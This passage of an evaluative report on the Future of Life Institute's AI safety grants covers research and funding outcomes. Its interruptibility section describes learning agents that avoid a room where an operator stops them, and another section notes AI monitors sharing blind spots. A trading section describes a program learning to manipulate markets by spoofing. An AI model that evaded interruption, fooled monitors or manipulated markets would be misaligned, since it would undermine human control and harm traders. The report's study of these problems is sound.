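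Two standard learning rules treat interruptions differently. Both estimate the value of an action by adding its immediate reward, r, to the value of what comes next, reduced by a factor γ because later rewards count for less:

- *Q-learning* uses r + γ × the value of the best next action.
- *Sarsa* uses r + γ × the value of the next action the robot actually takes.

In another example, a robot can earn a reward of 0.9 at every step in one room, or 1 at every step by using a second room. In the second room, an operator interrupts it at least half the time and makes it waste a step. Each later reward counts for half as much as the one before.

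| Choice | Value without interruptions | Value with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the first room | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Use the second room | 2.00 | Less than 1.75 |

Sarsa learns values that include the effect of interruptions, so it avoids the second room. Q-learning keeps using the second room because its values leave interruptions out: it assumes the best next action even when the operator imposes a different one. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Sarsa becomes safe if it calculates with an action it would have chosen itself instead of the one the operator imposed.

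The proofs require the stop command to fail sometimes, because if interruptions always worked from the start, the robot might never explore enough to learn its task. For a very general theoretical agent, the chance that the command works at step t is 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, the command would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether this chance could rise faster. They also did not know whether all learning algorithms could be made safe, such as policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly without first estimating the value of each action. Developers often train language models with methods of this family.

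The evidence that FLI paid for this result is weak. FLI lists the paper among the program's publications, but the paper's acknowledgments name the investor Alexander Tamas and people at DeepMind, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, not FLI. In *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), MIRI described Armstrong as one of its research associates, which may explain the listing.

### Policing and the speed of progress

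Weller proposed a group of AI agents whose only job would be to monitor other agents and report unusual behaviour. In his one-year project, he would consider whether to set traps for agents that misbehaved and whether to give the monitoring agents the power to intervene. Developers now often use one AI model to monitor another, but the method works poorly if both models have the same blind spots.

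Dietterich and Horvitz noted in 2015 that nobody had formally studied the limits on a machine's self-improvement. Selman's project aimed to do so using complexity theory, which measures how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If each extra step in a plan doubles the work, a computer 1,000 times faster can plan only about ten steps further in the same time. This is only a weak reason to doubt a sudden jump in ability, because a machine may not need perfect answers, just as chess programs beat every human player without solving chess.

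### The 2016 colloquium

In the summer of 2016, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, including Stuart Russell, Selman, Francesca Rossi and Thomas Dietterich. The series clearly helped build the field, because academics who had seldom worked with MIRI spent time with its staff on shared problems. Steunebrink took part in two workshops alongside researchers whose reliance on proof he had criticised.

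The lists of participants also suggest that the academics were willing to discuss safety with MIRI, but that few took up its most distinctive problems. Dietterich, Rossi and Alan Fern joined the workshop on making AI systems transparent, and Selman joined the one on robustness. Both subjects were close to existing academic research. None of the four is listed for the later workshops on specifying preferences and on dilemmas between several agents, where most participants were students or staff of small institutes. In August, MIRI held a separate workshop on logic, probability and reflection, the core of its own research, and all nine participants were its staff or regular collaborators.

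FLI's grant probably increased the amount of this work without changing its direction. MIRI had studied corrigibility and self-trust before the competition, and the $250,000 was only about a fifth of what it raised in 2014.

### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI later received much larger grants, including $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy in 2020. But in January 2024 it announced that during the previous year it had shifted its priorities from technical research to policy and public communication, though it continued some technical research. It had concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default, and it called for an international agreement to halt progress towards machines smarter than people until researchers understood them far better. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made this case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone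 Dies*.

This change does not show that MIRI's theorems were wrong. But the comparison with Tsiolkovsky depended on having plenty of time. The first satellite came 54 years after his equation, and MIRI no longer seemed to expect AI researchers to have that long.

The simpler ideas have been the most useful, while logical induction remains theoretical. Researchers have included safe interruptibility in small simulated tests for learning agents and extended the theory to several agents that learn together. Developers who train language models with human feedback commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. This limits optimisation much as a quantilizer does, though they did not necessarily get the idea from Taylor.

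## Funded work on policy, forecasting, ethics and training

The remaining 14 grants took 46 per cent of the recommended money, and nearly half of that share went to a single research center. The grants paid for research on how governments, armies, companies and markets would use AI and on when very capable systems might arrive. They also paid to train future researchers. Technical research alone could not meet the aims of the open letter, because a system that does what its owner wants can still do harm if the owner is reckless or hurried.

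### The Strategic AI Research Centre

FLI recommended $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge center under Nick Bostrom. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the proposal, under which the center would "formulate, analyze, and test" policies for highly capable AI before anyone built it. Bostrom cited nuclear fission as a precedent, since policy had come after the technology and left the world with catastrophic risks. He argued that AI safety strategies might take decades to implement, so governments that waited for superintelligence would start too late.

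The center opened in 2015 with Bostrom as its director. Its main recorded appointment was Miles Brundage, whom the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired as a policy research fellow, according to FHI's *Annual Review 2016* (2016). Most of the center's other authors, such as Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg, already worked at FHI, so it is hard to separate the center's work from what the institute would have produced anyway.

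Bostrom finished the best-known paper, "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", in April 2016. He asked whether AI developers should share their work, considering source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques and goals separately. He expected sharing to do mostly good in the short term, because more people could use and improve the technology. He was more worried about sharing in the period just before someone built a very powerful system.

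Suppose one developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months for extra safety tests. It can run the tests and still finish first. If both developers work from the same published code, the lead may shrink to one month, and the leader would fall behind if it ran the tests. Openness about code and science could therefore make it harder for a leading developer to be cautious and stay ahead. Openness about safety techniques doesn't have this drawback, because it helps whichever developer wins.

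Bostrom also saw advantages in openness, which could make it harder for one group to monopolise a powerful technology. Openness could also speed up progress, which would help people alive now, though future generations might gain more from a slower and safer transition. He did not reach a simple verdict for or against openness. The argument about lost time assumes that a developer with a long lead would use it to work on safety, but a company might prefer to use it to make profits.

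Ord presented an early paper on the same problem, which suggested that competitors might have strong incentives to avoid a reckless race if they were all rational. In the example, both developers lose if an unsafe system causes a catastrophe, so the second developer has a reason to let the first finish its tests. Ord also drafted a comparison between AI and the development of the atomic bomb. Brundage began work on a game-theoretic model of openness. In December 2016, Bostrom, Carrick Flynn and Allan Dafoe of Yale released a working paper on what good policy for superintelligence should achieve.

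Kumar also lists "Safely Interruptible Agents" among the center's publications, which is probably why FLI counted it among the program's results. But Armstrong held a fellowship in an initiative named after Alexander Tamas, the investor he and Orseau thanked.

The center also ran workshops. Ten people from MIRI came to Oxford in May 2016 for a week on the control of AI. At a four-day meeting with CSER, participants discussed surveillance and international governance, then looked for weak points in their own research agenda. Brundage helped organise a February 2017 workshop on "bad actors", with participants from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. That workshop led to a widely read 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, with Brundage as lead author.

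Flynn and Dafoe set up a research group on the global politics of AI, which had 11 research members and more than 30 volunteers by the end of 2016. By 2018, the main program to grow out of the center was the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), which Dafoe directed with Bostrom. Its staff studied China's AI strategy, relations between governments and AI companies, and the distribution of skilled people and computing hardware. Jade Leung, one of its researchers, acknowledged that they did not yet have policy recommendations robust enough for governments to act on. After only three years, the work was still well short of testing policies.

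Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, after what the institute called "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy. GovAI survived because it had left the university in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both at Cambridge, also survived. Cambridge was setting up the Leverhulme centre in 2016, and Kumar expected it to greatly extend the work of Bostrom's center over the following decade.

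FLI's grant thus gave early support to institutions that outlasted the grant's original host, but other funders soon paid for much more. The Leverhulme Trust funded the Cambridge centre named after it, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to about £13.4 million for FHI over three years. FLI can reasonably claim to have helped start GovAI, but it would be harder to show that nobody else would have paid for it, given how quickly larger sums followed.

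### AI Impacts and sudden jumps

Bostrom's worry about lost time matters more if AI advances suddenly. AI Impacts, a small project led by Katja Grace at MIRI, tried to find out how likely that was. FLI gave it $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) wrote that the grant and $8,700 from FHI would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

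Some people expected AI to improve with almost no warning, because a better algorithm needs no new factory and might come from one lucky idea. Grace looked for comparable jumps in the history of other technologies and measured each by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, gives two of the largest jumps.

The power of explosives relative to their weight doubled less than twice in the 1,100 years before nuclear weapons, so each doubling took at least 550 years. The first nuclear weapons brought more than 11 doublings, which would have taken about 6,050 years at the old rate. Physicists began to consider nuclear energy seriously only in 1939, six years before the first test.

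The other case is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Between 1911 and the 1980s, the highest temperature at which one worked rose from 4 to about 30 degrees above absolute zero. Scientists discovered a new class of ceramic superconductors in 1986, and within seven years the record was 130 degrees. Grace counted this as close to 100 years of progress at once. At the earlier average rate, the whole rise from 30 to 130 degrees would have taken nearly 300 years, so the estimate depends on how the earlier trend is projected and how much of the later rise counts as a single step.

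Nuclear weapons were the only case she found of substantially more than 100 years of progress in one step. Most of the technologies she studied had no jump, or one of 10 to 30 years. She concluded that large jumps are rare and that nobody should expect one by default. Because she looked for jumps, her cases probably make them seem more common than they are, which strengthens her conclusion.

Steady progress on one measure can look sudden on another, which makes it less reassuring than it sounds. A system that must get ten steps right in a row to finish a job will succeed about 35 per cent of the time if it is 90 per cent accurate on each step, and about 90 per cent of the time if it is 99 per cent accurate. An employer who cares only about finished jobs may see a useless system become useful within a few years, even though its accuracy rose smoothly.

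Grace applied the same approach to the idea of an intelligence explosion. People were already doing research that improved AI, so one could estimate how much a year of their work improved it and ask what would happen if machines did the work. She also compared computers with the brain, using a supercomputing benchmark that counts how many links in a network a machine can follow per second. She thought that if hardware prices fell more slowly than before, people should expect AI later.

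### Asking researchers for a date

AI Impacts is now better known for its surveys of AI researchers. In the first, 352 researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at almost everything by 2060. When asked a very similar question, they gave a date 75 years later, about 2135. Individual answers varied widely.

One version of the question was when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was when they could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. A job consists of tasks, so a consistent person should give similar dates for both. One possible reason for the gap is that people think of tasks as separate problems that researchers solve one at a time, but think of an occupation as something like surgery, which requires combining many skills and dealing with frightened patients. Respondents also answered questions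 about several particular jobs before the question about all jobs, which may have drawn their attention to the hardest ones.

The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Respondents who gave the chance that machines would reach that level within a set number of years tended to imply later dates than those who named the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent. Many respondents probably had no settled forecast and worked one out from cues in the question.

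AI Impacts asked both main questions again in 2022 and 2023:

| Survey | Researchers who replied | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 352 | 2060 | About 2135 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years closer and the date for occupations moved 48 years closer. In 2023, changing the question's wording still moved the answer by 69 years, more than a year of rapid progress in AI moved either date. The surveys are therefore more useful for following changes of opinion than for choosing a date to prepare for.

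FLI's grant could have supported only the first survey, since the money was to last until September 2016. Kumar dates that survey to 2015, but the Future of Humanity Institute reported that Grace, Dafoe and John Salvatier completed it in 2016. The researchers they approached had published at two machine learning conferences in 2015, which probably explains the earlier date. Grace did not mention a survey when she announced the grant, so FLI may have paid for some of her time without choosing to fund a survey.

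The later surveys had other funding. Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists $345,000 from Open Philanthropy for one of them, seven times FLI's original grant. FLI also supported AI Impacts again, recommending $162,000 for general costs (Future of Life Institute, *AI Impacts*, 2023).

### Meaningful human control of weapons

Heather Roff's project, for which FLI recommended $136,918, concerned autonomous weapons, which already existed. Diplomats at the United Nations had begun to discuss them, and many agreed that such weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase coined by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons and international law. Governments had not defined the phrase, partly so that they could keep talking. Roff and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing director, set out to clarify what it meant.

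The term "autonomous weapon" was unclear. The US Department of Defense defined it as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Roff objected that nobody knew whether "select" meant more than "detect". In three years of UN meetings, delegates had usually cited only two or three deployed weapons, such as Israel's Harpy. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to know what else armies were using.

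Roff answered by building a database from public information on weapons made by major manufacturers in the five largest arms-exporting countries: the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. Roff and Moyes (2017), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, counted 256 systems, while Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Heather Roff*, gives 284. Roff recorded whether each weapon had abilities such as navigation, target identification and learning. She then combined them into three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

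- *Self-mobility* covers the ability to move, navigate, home in on something and stay in an area.
- *Self-direction* covers finding, distinguishing and ranking targets.
- *Self-determination* covers planning, changing goals, learning, sharing information and deciding to attack.

If the four abilities under self-mobility had equal weight, a missile that could move, navigate and home in but not wait over an area would score 0.75. Roff used unequal weights, so her scores show relative differences and trends more reliably than exact amounts of autonomy. Most "smart" weapons scored high on mobility and direction, but few if any had much self-determination. Newer systems were moving toward more of it, because armies wanted to give them vaguer tasks and let them adapt.

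In a briefing paper for a UN meeting in April 2016, Roff and Moyes derived the need for meaningful control from two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantial sense. For example, an officer with ten seconds to approve a target shown as a red square on a screen would be part of the process but would have little to judge by.

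Their main conditions for meaningful control were that the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, that the user has accurate information, that humans have control during attacks, and that people can act or intervene in time. These conditions rule out the officer with the red square, but they don't specify how many seconds would be enough or how predictable a weapon must be. Two governments could therefore accept the list and still disagree about a particular weapon.

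Roff thought the common promise to keep a human "in the loop" was a distraction, because people will always decide whether to use autonomous weapons. She asked instead whether a commander could still judge each attack, as the laws of war require, by weighing the harm to civilians and taking precautions. In her view, a commander cannot pass this moral duty to a machine, because machines have no duties. In a later paper, which Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* summarises, she argued that a legal requirement for people to make these decisions would seriously limit autonomous weapons.

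This project reached its intended audience more directly than most of FLI's grants did. Roff and Moyes spoke at a Red Cross expert meeting in March 2016, at the UN talks in April, and in December at an event hosted by Canada during a review conference. LCFI, the Leverhulme centre at Cambridge, notes that the UN passed the subject to a formal group of governmental experts in 2017. The talks had been going on for three years by then and had several other sources of expert advice, so the project informed this step but probably did not cause it.

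Article 36 had done much of the early work on meaningful human control before FLI funded research on it. Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* presents the grant as a way to develop a concept already in use. The concept remains disputed. *Fellowship Spotlight*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, describes later research on how different interpretations of the phrase shape the debate over autonomous weapons.

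### Trading algorithms

Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan chose to study finance because AI was already making decisions there, often much faster than a person could follow. The project summary in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, begins with the 2008 crisis, which cost trillions of dollars in lost output. Financial crises start with changes in what people believe, for example about whether a bank can pay its debts. Programs that react to each other's trades could spread a false belief before anyone checked it.

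FLI recommended $200,000 for Wellman to study these risks with Uday Rajan, a finance professor at Michigan. They planned to build an artificial market in which trading programs choose among strategies. They would run it many times and use game theory to find a mix of strategies from which no trader would gain by switching. They could then add a manipulator or change a rule, and let the traders adapt again. If the traders couldn't adapt, a simulation might show that a new rule works against today's strategies but miss the ones traders would invent to get round it.

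*Spoofing* is one form of manipulation. Suppose a share trades at $10.00 and a program has 100,000 shares to sell. It places large buy orders at $9.99 that it will later cancel. Other programs respond to the apparent demand by raising their bids to $10.05. The spoofer sells to them, cancels its buy orders and earns an extra $5,000. A learning program might discover this trick even if its owner had told it only to make money, which is another example of a badly specified goal. Regulators already have laws against spoofing but may struggle to prove that anyone intended it.

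Wellman and Xintong Wang simulated spoofing in a 2017 study. Some of their traders ignored the list of outstanding orders, and others used it to predict prices. Those who used it helped the market work well, but they were also the ones a spoofer could mislead. When the researchers added a spoofer and let everyone adapt, fewer traders used the list, and the total gains from trading generally fell. In most versions of the market, the list was so useful that enough traders still relied on it for spoofing to work.

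The simulation matches the method in the grant proposal, but FLI's list of results ends in 2016 and does not show whether FLI funded this study. The list includes an earlier paper by Wellman and Rajan on the ethics of autonomous trading agents. The proposal also included plans to model how a panic spreads through networks of debt, but the list has no paper on that.

Wellman told the Future of Life Institute (2017) that he hoped to "redesign markets to make them safer for the AIs" and to end some of the competition for speed. Before the grant, he had studied one such change, which was to have exchanges match orders at intervals instead of continuously. If an exchange matches orders once a second, a program that reacts a thousandth of a second sooner than its rivals gains almost nothing.

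Wellman (2023) told a US Senate committee that he had studied AI and financial markets for about a dozen years. He therefore began around 2011, so FLI funded research that was already under way. He continued it in *Understanding the Implications of Advanced AI on Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2025), where he warned that newer AI could make market manipulation worse and open loopholes in regulation.

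### The other ten grants

The results in the table come mainly from the Future of Life Institute, whose list covers only about the first year of the projects. "None listed" means the list includes no product, though later work may exist.

| Project leader and amount | Promise | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Asaro, $116,974 | A book-length study of who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm | A 2016 conference paper and many talks; no book listed |
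| Seth Baum, $100,000 | A model of the ways superintelligence could arise and go wrong | Conference presentation in 2015; a model by Baum and Anthony Barrett appeared in 2017 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt, $119,670 | A model of which AI safety work is worth funding now | Informal models, presented in Oxford in 2016; no paper listed |
| Michael Webb, $76,318 | The best tax and subsidy policy during a move to full automation | None listed |
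| David Parkes, $200,000 | Rules that lead many separately owned AI systems to good results | Apparently a 2016 paper on learning while protecting privacy |
| Michael Wooldridge, $125,000 | The basis for a code of ethics for AI research | A workshop and papers; Paula Boddington's book on the subject appeared in 2017 |
| Wendell Wallach, $180,000 | Three workshops, a special report and two public symposia | First workshop held in April 2016, second planned for that autumn |
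| Moshe Vardi, $69,000 | A one-day meeting in Washington on AI and work in spring 2017 | None listed |
| Center for Applied Rationality, $111,757 | A 2016 workshop on reasoning for 45 AI students, with later contact | None listed |
| SPARC, $88,050 | A summer program for gifted high school students | None listed |

Baum planned to use *fault trees*, which engineers use to break an accident down into the events that lead to it. Suppose a catastrophe requires that someone builds superintelligence, its goals are wrong and attempts to contain it fail. If the chances of these events are 50, 40 and 50 per cent, each assuming the earlier events have happened, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. A policy that halves the chance of failed containment also halves the chance of catastrophe. The tree shows where a policy would help, but nobody has good evidence for the probabilities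 in it.

Cotton-Barratt's model addressed a choice that FLI also faced, between funding work that would matter if powerful AI came soon and funding work on more distant problems. Work on distant problems can wait until more people are available to do it, while the more urgent work has to happen now. People are also better at answering near-term questions. The best use of money therefore depends on how likely powerful AI is to arrive by each date, which the surveys of researchers did not settle.

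The problem Webb studied was that automation might require higher taxes on the people whose work still drove it. If 20 people in 100 are unemployed and each receives $20,000, the other 80 must pay $5,000 each. If 80 are unemployed, the remaining 20 must pay $80,000 each and may well work less hard. The calculation changes if the government can also tax the owners of the machines.

Parkes hoped to use ideas from *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that looks for rules that make selfish choices produce good results. In one type of auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders gain nothing by lying about what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. Parkes wanted similar rules for AI systems with different owners, so that safety would not depend on every owner's good intentions.

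Open Philanthropy later thought it somewhat likely that at least some of the policy and strategy projects would have happened without the competition. The conference grants are more likely to have created something new, because they paid for meetings between people who might not otherwise have met. Wallach's first workshop, at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State, brought together 25 people, including representatives of the US Office of Naval Research and the World Economic Forum. Russell and Selman helped lead it. For the second workshop, the organisers invited some scientists who had never worked on AI safety, hoping they would take it up.

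The two training grants would take longer to show results. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit in Berkeley, argued that even very intelligent people reason badly about unfamiliar risks and that practice could help. SPARC, a summer program, taught AI and reasoning to teenagers who could do mathematics at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and encouraged them to consider careers in AI safety. A student who was 17 in 2016 would have finished a doctorate in about 2025 at the earliest. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether SPARC had influenced the student's choice of subject, because it selected students who were already likely to go into research.

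## What the funders found when they assessed the program

When Open Philanthropy joined the program in August 2015, it promised to follow the projects and publish its impressions. It also warned, in the account GiveWell published, that it did not expect to know with confidence how well the projects were succeeding, because their full benefits lay in the field's long-term development.

Open Philanthropy published its assessment on 1 April 2017, when the projects had been running for a year and a half. Most of its judgments come from Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant, and Daniel Dewey, who had since become Open Philanthropy's program officer for risks from advanced AI. The assessment appears to be the fullest published evaluation of the 37 grants.

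### The verdicts of April 2017

Open Philanthropy sorted many of the grants into groups. One group went to people and organisations in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

| Group | Grants | Would similar work have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No opinion given |
| Promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
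| Policy and strategy projects that it would probably not have funded | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and organisations in the effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely |
| Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC | 2 | No opinion given |

The groups add up to 29 grants, so at least eight of the 37 received no verdict. The groups may overlap, since a policy project can also come from someone in the effective altruism community, and in that case more than eight received no verdict.

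The group of nine projects, about a quarter of the grants, was the only one whose research Open Philanthropy said would probably not have happened without the program. The share that depended on the program could be larger, because some of the four projects Open Philanthropy rated most highly may also have needed the money. Dewey had little confidence in either judgment, since nobody had examined the projects in depth.

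The six policy projects may have received a larger share of the money than their number suggests. If Bostrom's center was one of them, more than a fifth of the program's money went to projects that Open Philanthropy would probably not have chosen to fund. But its staff had reviewed these projects only briefly and had little confidence in this judgment too.

Open Philanthropy also tried to assess what its own $1,186,000 had achieved. It was less sure than in 2015 that the extra projects had depended on its money. Based on first-year reports, six of the roughly eight projects that had been below the funding line seemed to have gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy gave no comparable figure for the projects above the line, so readers cannot tell whether the projects the panel ranked higher did better.

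Lempel believed the results of taking part were worth the money, but was less confident that they were worth the considerable time he had spent. Open Philanthropy hoped the program had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider safety, made the subject more respectable and opened new lines of research, but it did not know how large these benefits were. It thought its own money had probably added little to them, because Musk's gift would have paid for a competition anyway.

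### Relabeled research

Open Philanthropy's main concern in its assessment was relabeling, which FLI had promised not to fund. Open Philanthropy's staff were "somewhat more concerned" about this in 2017 than when they made the grant.

For example, a professor who has spent ten years making image classifiers more accurate in fog could correctly tell a funder that mistakes in fog are a safety problem, then publish the paper she had already planned. This would add to the count of safety papers without changing anyone's research. The same money could have paid for her to study how a classifier might detect that fog had made it unreliable and alert a person to take over. Both projects could have the same title, so a reviewer might struggle to tell them apart.

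The grants to effective altruists raise a different doubt, because the recipients would probably have worked on safety anyway, perhaps with another donor's money. FLI's grant would then have freed that donor to fund something else, possibly more safety research. Money freed by a grant for relabeled work is more likely to go to the professor's usual subject.

The low budgets that had surprised Open Philanthropy, about $60,000 a year for many projects, may have encouraged relabeling. The Future of Life Institute's total of $7.1 million gives a similar average of about $64,000 a year per grant if all 37 lasted three years, or about $52,000 without Bostrom's center.

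If a student costs $80,000 a year, $60,000 pays for nine months. The professor has to find the rest elsewhere, perhaps from a grant for other work. This is easiest when the project is close to what the other funder already supports. Open Philanthropy did not draw this connection, and FLI's advice to finalists to ask for less would by itself explain many of the low budgets. But a funder that wants researchers to change direction probably has to pay for at least one person to work full time.

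Open Philanthropy did not say how many projects it suspected. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) allows a rough check, because it includes notes on what FLI thought each publication contributed. FLI gave a clear reason for the paper by Evans and colleagues on inconsistent people, saying that a machine that allows for human limitations can better understand what its operators want.

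The reason is much weaker for a paper by Aijun Bai and Stuart Russell on a planning method. FLI explained that the method groups similar situations, which gives agents "further foresight" about their next actions. Foresight could help a machine avoid harm, but also achieve almost any other goal. FLI's rules excluded research that only made AI more capable.

Russell's grant also supported work on the game in which a robot learns what a person wants, one of the program's most original results. One grant can therefore pay for both new safety research and ordinary AI research, which a count of relabeled projects would not show.

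### How independent the assessment was

Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects so it could give its impressions without damaging anyone's reputation. Outsiders therefore cannot compare its verdicts with the published work. It did name the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, both of which it had since funded separately. It also praised a 2016 workshop organised by Jacob Steinhardt, and disclosed that he was one of its technical advisers.

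Its 2015 account gives some idea of its preferences. According to GiveWell, Open Philanthropy had low confidence in its choice of promising subjects but was glad to see projects on transparency, unfamiliar conditions, uncertainty and forecasting, such as those of Manuela Veloso, Thomas Dietterich and Stefano Ermon. It also thought early work on learning values might be useful, and named Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano. These opinions were about proposals, since none of the projects had started when the panel chose them, and may not match the 2017 verdicts.

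Dewey had co-written the priorities document and helped FLI run the competition, and then assessed the outcome as an employee of the program's second funder. Lempel was also partly assessing his own work. FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication, as they had in 2015.

The two organisations also had a continuing relationship. Open Philanthropy made a grant for FLI's general costs in 2016, a year before it assessed the program. *Future of Life Institute General Support*, which explains that grant, says Open Philanthropy had been impressed with FLI's past work but had reservations about FLI's plans.

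Dewey and Lempel knew the projects better than an outsider would have, and they reported several things that reflected poorly on them, including the two disappointing projects and Lempel's doubts about his time. Their criticisms probably deserve more trust than their praise, because they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of a program they had helped create.

### The count of 43 papers

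To give a rough idea of how far safety research had spread, Open Philanthropy repeated two figures from the Future of Life Institute (FLI): 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. FLI gave the same figures at the front of its annual report for 2016, but later in the report it wrote more cautiously of "over 40 academic publications".

The cautious wording is the accurate one. The Future of Life Institute's list has exactly 43 entries, but many are not peer-reviewed papers in the usual sense. Sorted by the place of publication that FLI gives, they divide as follows:

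| Type | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | 25 | Six at AAAI's main conference; three each at conferences on machine learning (NIPS), uncertainty (UAI) and artificial general intelligence (AGI); ten elsewhere |
| Workshop and symposium papers | 8 | Papers by Peter Asaro, Paula Boddington, Evans, Francesca Rossi, Jessica Taylor, and Michael Wellman with Uday Rajan, and two with Roman Yampolskiy as an author |
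| Reports, working papers and preprints | 7 | Three by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues; one each by Bostrom, Andrew Critch and Evans; a technical report from 2013 |
| Journal pieces | 2 | A commentary by Boddington and two pages by Joshua Greene in *Science* |
| No place of publication given | 1 | A paper by Erin Taylor on ethical decisions |

Conference papers and journal pieces total 27. Many workshops also review submissions, though usually less strictly, and including workshop papers raises the total to 35. On its own evidence, FLI's figure is too high by at least eight, or by 16 if only conferences and journals count. Some of the unreviewed papers may have passed review later.

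The research can be good despite the wrong label. "Logical Induction", one of the most ambitious results, is listed as a working paper, while the paper on planning ahead appeared at a major conference. Reviewers at such conferences judge whether a paper is sound and new, not necessarily whether it makes AI safer.

The publication dates are a bigger problem for using the list to measure what the grants caused. Eleven of the 43 publications had appeared by the end of February 2016, less than six months after the projects were due to start. One of them, the 2013 report, came out more than a year before the Puerto Rico conference. The grants may have helped researchers finish or present some of the other ten, but probably prompted few of them.

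Most of the 87 workshops were meetings that grantees merely attended, since the grants funded only 15 workshops, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's list of talks and meetings includes a talk by Wellman on 4 June 2015 and two by Rossi that April and June, all before FLI announced the winners. Asaro spoke at two workshops on blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin. Grantees may well have spread the idea of AI safety at such meetings, but the number of meetings does not show how many listeners took it up.

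### The claims about NSF and DARPA

Open Philanthropy suggested the program might also have influenced two American government funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA. This would matter because a change in what these agencies fund can redirect many more researchers than 37 small grants can.

NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* of 28 August 2015 gives the claim about NSF some support. It invited proposals on AI systems that recognise their own limits, predict their own breakdown and act appropriately. Its topics included measures of uncertainty, self-repair and ways to ensure a system's behaviour after deployment. These topics are close to several of FLI's, and Dietterich's project would have fitted the call well.

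Open Philanthropy understood that Russell had argued for including language similar to FLI's, and that Hector Munoz-Avila, a program director at NSF, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. NSF's invitation lists Munoz-Avila as one of two people to contact, which fits this account. But the invitation doesn't mention FLI or the open letter, and gives growing interest among researchers as its reason.

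NSF issued its invitation four days before the funded projects were due to start, so their results cannot have influenced it. The open letter and the call for proposals had been public for seven months, so they could have influenced it. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the competition, rather than the letter, had anything to do with Munoz-Avila's approach to Russell.

NSF's invitation also brought no new money. The agency described it as "neither a special competition nor a new program", and safety proposals competed with all others for the existing budget. Professors could still learn from it that NSF regarded such work as part of ordinary computer science, which may have encouraged some to apply. NSF had no dedicated program until 2023, when it introduced the one described in its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*.

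Open Philanthropy thought DARPA's explainable AI program might be related to the interest and press coverage around FLI's competition, but said it had no specific information about a causal connection.

DARPA's own documents point to other causes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, its call for proposals of 10 August 2016, explained that early AI systems reasoned in steps people could more or less read, whereas newer ones learn their own internal representations, which makes them work better but harder to understand. This is a practical problem for an army, because an intelligence analyst needs to know why software recommends investigating some activity further, and an operator needs to understand an autonomous vehicle to decide when to use it.

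DARPA cited works dating back to 1975, none of which is among FLI's 43 publications. Gunning and Aha give the same reasons for the program in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. David Gunning managed the program, which DARPA began planning in 2015. The open letter could therefore have influenced it, but the timing is not evidence that it did.

Even the subject matter overlaps less than it seems to. FLI had funded Veloso to make robots explain themselves, but her robots kept a readable record of their routes, much like the older systems that DARPA described. DARPA mainly wanted explanations of what machines had learned from data. It planned to develop networks with internal features that were easier to understand, simpler models that people could follow, and methods that approximately explain an opaque model by testing it from the outside.

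Open Philanthropy concluded from these two cases that academics such as Russell might have more influence on government calls for research than it had expected. The NSF case supports this conclusion, but it involves only one well-known professor and one invitation. The DARPA case adds almost no evidence.

### FLI's later reports

FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) credited its grantees with 33 academic papers and participation in 118 conferences and workshops in 2017. Unlike the 2016 report, it does not list the publications, so readers cannot check what the 33 papers were about or how many had passed peer review.

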